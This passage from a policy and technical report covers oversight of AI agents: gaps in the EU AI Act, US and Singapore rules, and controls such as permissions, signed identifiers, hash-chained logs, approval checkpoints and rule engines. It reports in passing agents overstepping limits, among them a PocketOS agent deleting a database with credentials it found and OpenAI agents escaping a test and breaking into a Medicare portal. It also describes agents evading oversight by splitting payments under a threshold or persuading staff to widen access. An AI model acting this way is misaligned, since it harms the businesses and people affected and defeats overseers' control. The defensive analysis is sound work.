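Lawmakers said they delayed these duties because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Both are good reasons, since a provider can hardly design for oversight without knowing how a regulator will judge the design. But the delay gives employers another 16 months in which they can let an agent sort applicants without any duty under Articles 14 or 26. European data protection law does already restrict fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and discrimination law applies whether or not the employer uses AI.

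The package also weakened a duty that applies to every AI system. Companies once had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Lawmakers wanted to spare small businesses a burden, but the Act gives people who supervise ordinary office agents little other protection against being put in charge of something they don't understand.

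### Speed, several agents and actions that cannot be undone

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes a supervisor can follow what a system does and stop it in time, which agents make difficult. If an agent takes two actions a second and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice a problem and press stop, the agent will have taken 40 more actions by then. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

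Stopping an agent also may not solve the problem. Article 14 calls for a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Suppose a recruiter stops an agent halfway through sending 500 rejections based on a misread form. By then 250 people have been turned down, and some may accept other jobs before the employer can correct the mistake. An automatic shutdown has a further weakness, because someone has to specify its triggers in advance.

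Oversight gets harder when several agents work together. If all the agents can exchange messages, five agents form ten pairs and 20 agents form 190 (n(n − 1)/2 for n agents). An error can also arise between agents that each seem to work correctly. For example, one agent might extract years of experience from each CV and count parental leave as unemployment, and a second might then rank applicants by those figures. Someone who supervises only the second agent would find that it ranked the figures correctly and could miss the error.

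In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight to the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to agents and passes results between them. In the hiring example, a supervisor at that level could compare the original CV with the final rank. This works only if one organisation runs all the agents. When an applicant's own agent negotiates with the employer's, neither side's supervisor can see the whole exchange.

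### Nobody with the whole picture

The hiring example also shows what Gardhouse and colleagues call the "many-hands problem", in which several organisations each hold part of the knowledge and control that oversight needs. The employer may notice that few parents get interviews, but not know why. The agent's builder could trace the error through the agent's steps, but may never see who gets interviews. The model developer could improve how the model reads CVs, but may not know that anyone uses it for hiring.

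The Act requires the model developer to give information to the agent's builder, and the builder to give information to the employer. Gardhouse and colleagues think the required information is too general to support close supervision of an agent. A model developer also can't describe in advance how its model will behave with tools that others add later.

An error can also come from an outside tool, such as a service that turns PDF files into text. The maker of such a tool is generally neither a model provider nor a system provider. The Act relies mainly on contracts to make these companies cooperate, and a small agent builder may lack the bargaining power to negotiate a useful contract.

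### Whether the Act already covers agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents", because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. It adds that its views are "only preliminary" and that it may develop further strategies. Staes-Polet (2025), in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, likewise finds that the Act regulates both the models and the agents built on them.

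There is a good case for basing rules on how a system is used. A rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether an agent, a simpler program or a recruiter made the mistake. A legal definition of "agent" could also become outdated quickly, and companies might redesign products to fall just outside it.

The Act's duties on model providers fill part of the gap left by the high-risk list. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The voluntary code of practice requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control and to test models with the kinds of tools an agent would use. If the risk is unacceptable, they must hold the model back or restrict it. When Gardhouse and colleagues counted, 24 providers had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta.

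The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires a provider to assign four jobs within the company: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people who do these jobs must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Article 26 does not set out jobs and resources in the same detail for employers, such as the one whose recruiter has 18 seconds per applicant.

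Gardhouse and colleagues agree that the Act applies to agents in principle but argue that its duties fit agents badly, so showing that the definitions cover agents doesn't answer their objection. The model duties also concern systemic risks, and an agent that deletes a small company's database doesn't pose a systemic risk. An agent doing ordinary office work can therefore cause serious harm even though its deployer has no duty under the Act to supervise it.

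Extending Article 14 to every agent would be excessive, since a florist who uses one to sort emails doesn't need a trained overseer. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest paying more attention to an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. A law could, for example, require oversight of any agent that can make large payments or delete a customer's records, whatever its intended purpose. The florist's agent would then need oversight only if it were given one of these abilities.

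### Too few people to enforce it

Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models and have them restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The independent experts who led the code's drafting had proposed 100 for the AI safety unit. Gardhouse and colleagues put pay for senior technical staff at $52,000–109,000 at the AI Office, compared with $126,000–175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk duties, and several countries were still setting theirs up in mid-2026.

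An early case suggests that the duties are hard to enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that, by the Commission's account, OpenAI did not file an incident report that the Act required. The case supports the Commission's view that the Act can apply to models still in testing.

### The United States and Singapore

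The United States has no general law like the AI Act. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but an October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. Testing a model before release could reveal dangerous abilities, but it can't show whether an employer will later check the agent's work.

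In the United States, the use of agents by businesses falls mostly under existing sector rules, such as employment law for hiring and professional licensing for medicine. These rules can penalise a discriminatory rejection, but there is no general federal duty to have a trained person supervise the agent that made it. California and New York have laws on advanced AI that apply to large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that regulating by developer size avoids having to classify each system by its purpose, but can miss a capable agent from a small company.

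Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can use before they deploy it. It also recommends human approval at significant points, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks on whether the human oversight works. The framework warns about automation bias as well.

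This advice fits agents better than Article 14 does, because it starts from what an agent can do and applies to office assistants as well as recruitment tools. But the framework is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. From December 2027, EU law will require employers to supervise hiring agents, though regulators can enforce this only if they discover violations.

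## Permissions, identifiers, logs and stop controls for agents

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act lists what a supervisor must be able to do, but leaves providers to work out how to make it possible. Engineers had proposed ways to do this before the Act became law. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests seven practices, including human approval for important actions, a ledger of what the agent has done, an identifier for each agent and a dependable way to switch it off.

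Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that has to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake and buys a plane ticket to Japan instead. The model's developer, the company running the agent, the user and the airline could each have prevented the purchase, so each can blame the others. The researchers therefore want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated.

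Alan Chan and colleagues later developed the idea of "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agent that connect its actions to someone, shape how it deals with others, and help people detect and repair harm. They compare these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web pages.

A hypothetical payment shows how the main controls work. Priya, who works in a company's accounts department, asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for €18,400 and mark it as paid in a database that several departments share. The company paid this invoice last week, but nobody updated the database. The copy in Priya's inbox also comes from a fraudster, who changed the supplier's bank account number.

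### Limited permissions

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Priya's agent can read invoices, pay accounts on the company's supplier list and change the payment status in the database, but it can't edit anyone's bank details. When it tries to pay the account on the fraudulent invoice, the payment software blocks the transfer. The agent can still pay the real supplier a second time, though, because that account is on the list.

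Permissions restrict the kinds of action an agent can take, but they don't prevent mistaken payments of a permitted kind. When the software refuses a payment to an unlisted account, it should also alert a person, because the refusal is a sign of fraud. Otherwise the agent may switch to the listed account and carry on.

Agents often have much broader access than this. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that many developers give agents long-lived API keys, secret codes that let one program use another. These keys often give access to everything a service offers, and anyone who finds one can use it. It is safer to give the agent a token that works for one service and one task and expires soon, for example after 15 minutes. Most thieves would find such a token too late to use it, whereas they might use a stolen year-long key for months.

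An agent may also find a way around its limits. The agent at PocketOS found credentials that gave it much more access than its task required. Shavit and colleagues describe a less technical way, in which an agent persuades a person to take an action it can't take itself. For example, Priya's agent might ask a colleague by email to add the new account to the supplier list.

Coding agents already come with permission lists, and other suppliers are adding similar controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a platform that controls an agent's identity, authority and access while it runs, with optional monitoring by hardware. The platform's launch shows that Nvidia expects demand for these controls, but not how many customers restrict their agents.

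### Identifiers that name a responsible party

If the agent logs in with Priya's password, the bank will record that Priya made the payment. An investigator then can't separate what she did from what the agent did, and she may take the blame for a payment she never saw. NIST says people commonly share their credentials with agents in this way.

An agent with its own identifier would instead present a signed credential. The credential might identify it as agent 12 at Priya's company, acting for Priya and allowed to pay supplier invoices until 5 p.m. The bank checks the digital signature to confirm that the company issued the credential and nobody has altered it. If agent 12 hands part of the job to another agent, that agent's credential should still name Priya and grant no more authority than agent 12 had.

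The identifier lets the bank or the supplier find out whom to contact after the duplicate payment, but it does not prevent the payment, which is made with valid credentials. Services Australia lacked this information about the intruder in its Medicare portal. But an agent that breaks into a server may not present a credential, so identifiers are more useful for transactions than for intrusions.

Companies can use existing standards for agents that work inside their own systems. OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE gives each running program its own identity. NIST reports that many suppliers are building registries and credentials for agents. Progress is slower for consumers, because a shop may not be able to tell a customer's agent from the customer. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that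 the infrastructure agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

### Audit trails that reveal tampering

An audit trail is a record of an agent's actions from which others can reconstruct what happened and who authorised it. A useful record of Priya's payment would look something like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | 10:02, Priya: pay invoice 4471 and mark it as paid |
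| Agent and authority | Agent 12, acting for Priya, supplier payments only |
| Rules in force | Payments policy, version 8 |
| Blocked action | 10:03, payment to an account not on the supplier list |
| Evidence used | Invoice 4471; database status "unpaid" |
| Approval | 10:15, treasurer |
| Actions | 10:16, €18,400 sent to the supplier's listed account; status changed to "paid" |

An investigator could see from this record that the agent read the invoice correctly but relied on an outdated database entry. A log that listed only the payment would leave the cause unclear.

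Someone with administrator access could edit an ordinary log to hide a mistake. One defence is a hash chain. For each new record, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the record's contents and the code of the record before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing the amount in record 50 changes its code, which changes the code of record 51 and every later one. An auditor who recomputes the codes will find that they don't match the stored ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes to match the false entry, so the company should regularly send the latest code to an outside auditor. If it does this once a day, someone could still rewrite that day's records before the code goes out.

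A hash chain reveals changes to a log but doesn't prevent them. It also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. As in the fruit-fly laboratory, somebody still has to read the log and understand it.

### Checkpoints before irreversible actions

A checkpoint holds an action until a person or a separate program approves it. To avoid approval fatigue, Priya's company uses checkpoints only for payments above €5,000, which the treasurer must approve. The database update needs no approval because anyone in accounts can correct it.

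If the screen shows only the invoice and the database entry, the treasurer will probably approve the duplicate payment, because both suggest that the company owes the money. If it also shows a bank statement with €18,400 going to the same supplier last week, the mistake is obvious. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that a checker needs evidence that differs meaningfully from what the agent used. A second AI model that reads the same database may repeat the error.

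The timing of a review matters as much as the evidence. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a coding agent whose work a person reviews before it joins the main program. The review is too late if the agent's tests have already contacted an outside service or exposed a password. In Priya's case, the software should also hold the database update until the payment clears. If the agent marked the invoice as paid and the treasurer then refused the payment, other departments would rely on a false record.

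An agent can easily stay under a badly written threshold, by accident or on purpose. The agent could send four payments of €4,600, each below the €5,000 threshold, and the treasurer would see none of them. A better rule would apply the threshold to the total of all payments for the same invoice.

### Pause and rollback

A pause stops an agent from taking new actions, and a rollback restores an earlier state. Suppose the treasurer approves the payment and Priya notices the duplicate five minutes later. Pausing the agent prevents the next payment but can't retrieve this one, so the company has to ask the supplier for a refund or a credit.

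Rolling back the database would be a mistake, even though it is easy. The agent made the second payment because the database's earlier state marked the invoice as unpaid, and restoring that entry could lead to a third. Rollback only restores an earlier state, so someone still has to work out what the correct state is.

Stopping an agent halfway can also cause trouble. If Priya halts it after the payment but before the update, the database again shows the invoice as unpaid. Shavit and colleagues suggest that an agent prepare a fallback in advance. In their example, someone switches off an agent after it has sent two of five meeting invitations, and a fallback script tells the two invitees that the meeting may not happen. For Priya, the fallback could be a message listing the unfinished steps.

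Amazon Web Services (2026) warns in a slide deck that killing an agent can corrupt the systems that depend on it. Companies that improvise during a security incident can do more damage than the attacker because they haven't mapped which parts of the business rely on which software.

An order to stop an agent should also reach any other agents it started, and should work even if the agents don't cooperate. Cancelling an agent's credentials helps because a bank, for example, will then refuse its payments even if the program keeps running. AI systems that monitor other agents may trigger a stop faster than a person could, but they can also make mistakes.

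### Rules for what an agent may, must and must not do

A permission list covers what an agent may do, but organisations also impose duties and allow exceptions. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose writing all of these as rules that a computer can apply. "Deontic" comes from the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission. Their system has four kinds of rule, which Priya's company might use like this:

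- Permission: the agent may pay suppliers on the list.
- Prohibition: the agent must not pay more than €5,000 by itself.
- Obligation: after any payment above €5,000, the agent must notify the finance director within an hour.
- Dispensation: the agent need not send that notice if the supplier has a fixed monthly contract.

The company also writes priority rules for conflicts, for example that the treasurer's approval outranks the €5,000 prohibition. The system then handles the €18,400 payment in five steps:

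1. Software outside the agent intercepts the payment and reduces it to who is acting, what they want to do and what it affects.
2. It checks any approval that came with the request and discards it unless it comes from an authority that the policy names.
3. A rule engine looks for rules that apply. It refuses the payment if there is no valid approval, and allows it if there is one.
4. If it allows the payment, it gives the agent the duty to notify the finance director and starts the clock.
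5. It records which rule it applied and which version of the policy was in force.

If the engine crashes or finds no rule that applies, it refuses the action. The language model takes no part in the decision, so even if a hidden instruction in the invoice led the agent to attempt a forbidden payment, the engine would still block it. In preliminary tests, each check took under 10 milliseconds, so 1,000 checks would add less than 10 seconds to an agent's work.

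The rules can also cover whole categories. A company can forbid agents to read health information and tell the system that a child's cancer record is a kind of health record. The ban then covers that record, and any type added to the category later, without a new rule. The ban works only if somebody has labelled the records correctly.

Duties are harder to enforce than prohibitions. The engine can block a payment, but it can't make the agent notify the finance director. It can only track the deadline and alert someone when the agent misses it. The engine would also allow the duplicate payment once the treasurer had approved it, unless the company had written a rule against paying an invoice twice.

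### Permissions that widen without a decision

Joshi and colleagues use the term "authority creep" for the gradual loosening of an agent's limits. A company starts with a cautious pilot, then removes confirmations and raises thresholds one at a time. Eventually the agent has the powers of a high-risk system, but the company still supervises it as a pilot. The paper cites a description of this from financial services, in which no one made a bad decision but no one ever decided to give the agent those powers.

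Suppose that Priya's company finds the treasurer's approvals tiresome and raises the €5,000 limit by 25% on six occasions:

€5,000 × 1.25⁶ ≈ €19,073

The agent can now send €18,400 without the treasurer seeing it, although nobody proposed almost quadrupling the limit. Each increase may have required changing only one number in a settings file.

Under Joshi and colleagues' proposal, the limit is part of the policy, so raising it is a policy change that leaves a record. The record would show who approved each increase, but that person could still approve all six. Showing the approver the original limit beside the new one would help. So would an expiry date, after which the limit returned to €5,000 unless somebody renewed the increase. Joshi and colleagues want such policy changes to require a higher authority's approval, but have not yet worked out a formal procedure.

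The evidence so far is a prototype and a set of worked examples. The prototype simulates credential checks, and its log is append-only but not tamper-evident. The researchers were still connecting it to the software that companies use to run agents. They acknowledge that writing the rules takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, which few teams have.

### Keeping the controls connected to the same act

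A company can have all of these controls and still be unable to explain a payment, because its records can be accurate but hard to match. For example, the treasurer's approval might contain an invoice number, the bank's record a transaction number, and the database log only "agent 12".

Shi and DiFranzo follow a single act through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation (a way for people to challenge what the agent did). They argue that reduced supervision is accountable only if three things "remain connected for the same delegated act". The first is oversight, which covers when the agent must pause or stop. The second is governance, which covers who authorised the act, who can question it and who must repair any damage. The third is whether the people involved can understand and use the controls. Giving each act one number that appears in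 every record would make the three much easier to connect.

Being able to contest an agent's actions matters most to people who never chose the agent. The supplier that receives an unexpected €18,400 needs the payment number, the reason the company gave for the payment and the name of someone who can correct it. The supplier doesn't need Priya's instructions or the agent's full log. A complaints address that leads to a general feedback queue would not be enough.

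Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents to see how much outsiders can learn about these stages. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| Feature | Documents that described it clearly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent can use | 40 | 63% |
| Records of what it did | 37 | 59% |
| Where checkpoints come | 6 | 10% |
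| Independent checking | 4 | 6% |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 3% |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 2% |

More than 3% of agents may be able to undo their actions, since another 38 documents described recovery in part and companies may have controls they don't publish. One of the two researchers did the main coding, and the pair chose documents rich in technical detail instead of a representative sample. Research papers about coding agents also rarely need to explain a complaints procedure. But the gap is large, and it appeared in both the research papers and the other documents. It suggests that publishing more logs would add to what outsiders already know best and do little for someone who needs a mistake corrected.

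The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by Staufer and colleagues, covers 30 agent products. Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them, and there was no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but a company choosing an agent to handle payments would have little basis for comparing products.

### NIST's work on standards for agents

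Identifiers are of little use if every supplier has its own kind and a bank can't read most of them. The US government is trying to encourage common standards through a programme that began on 17 February 2026, according to *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems* (Werner, 2026). The programme's official page, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, describes a plan to support industry-led standards and open protocols so that agents can work securely for their users and with one another.

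Much was still unsettled in the early work. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, asked how a company might identify its agents and what information an identifier needs to carry. The centre plans a demonstration project. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project will focus on agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use. That would cover Priya's database, but not necessarily a payment to an outside bank.

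NIST has published related guidance since the summer:

- In August, its post on identity described the problems with shared passwords, long-lived keys and too many approval requests.
- On 15 September, NIST (2026) released final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.
- In October, it issued incident practices with two other US agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
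- On 27 October, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, continued the series on identity.
- On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce them, with comments open until 18 December.

The most relevant practices for stopping an agent are in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It tells them to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses, to limit network access to an approved list where possible, and to build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. It also tells them to verify that the agent is contained before restarting it, and to give outsiders a way to report incidents.

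This advice applies to the break-in at the Medicare portal by OpenAI's agent, but an approved list might not have prevented it. The agent was looking for a public statistic, so the list could well have included the portal's public pages. OpenAI would still have needed to notice when the agent went beyond them.

None of this guidance is binding, but Pillsbury, another law firm, points out that NIST's frameworks often influence what regulators expect and buyers require. For example, a bank could refuse to buy an agent that shares its users' passwords, which would give suppliers a reason to follow the guidance without a new law.

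### What the controls cost

Having a person review a payment costs much more than a rule check, which costs almost nothing. Suppose Priya's company makes 200 payments a month above €5,000, and the treasurer, whose time costs €60 an hour, spends five minutes reviewing each. The reviews cost €1,000 a month, so they pay for themselves if they prevent one unrecovered loss of €18,400 about every 18 months. Reviewing 10,000 small purchases the same way would cost €50,000 a month, and most mistakes in those purchases would be cheap to fix.

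Companies therefore have good reason to vary the controls with the risk, as Shi and DiFranzo recommend. The expense of writing and maintaining the rules is harder to reduce, because a small company may need almost as many rules as a large one. The small company will probably depend on controls that its bank or software supplier has built, and on default settings that it doesn't fully understand.

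### Privacy and the power to issue identifiers

Logs used to trace an agent's payments can also reveal sensitive information about the people involved. They may show when an employee starts work, how often a treasurer hesitates and what a supplier charges. Shavit and colleagues warn that people may censor themselves if they think someone is monitoring how they use an agent.

Recording less reduces this risk but can remove the evidence someone needs in a dispute. For example, the prototype by Joshi and colleagues logs the names of the details it checked but not their values, which protects privacy but prevents an investigator from fully reconstructing the decision. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each person a different view of the same record. The auditor would see the policy and the approvals, while the supplier would see only the payment it received. The company would keep records long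 enough for people to discover a mistake, but not indefinitely.

Whoever issues identifiers can decide whose agents may take part in a market. If banks accepted agents from only two issuers, a developer that both had turned away could not enter the market. A government could also use a registry of identifiers to find out who runs an agent that criticises it. Shavit and colleagues worry that monitoring could be used for central control, especially under authoritarian governments. They propose keeping identifiers optional in many settings, while allowing a bank or a holder of private data to demand one.

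Having several issuers and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. Open standards would help too, since a company could change issuers without rebuilding its agents. But open standards can also serve national interests. NIST's page says the initiative should help in "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier", which may make other governments reluctant to depend on it.

### Agents outside the scheme

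Criminals have no reason to register their agents, and an agent that uses a person's own account can pass as that person. Shavit and colleagues accept that attribution won't help people who never had a chance to identify the agent that harmed them. Despite these limits, banks and government agencies can refuse high-stakes requests from agents without identifiers. This restricts what unidentified agents can do and requires honest companies' agents to identify themselves when making such requests.

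That doesn't help when an agent gets in through a security flaw, as OpenAI's did at the Medicare portal, because the agent never asks for permission. Outsiders then rely on their ordinary defences and on the developer to apply these controls to its own agents, including those it is still testing.
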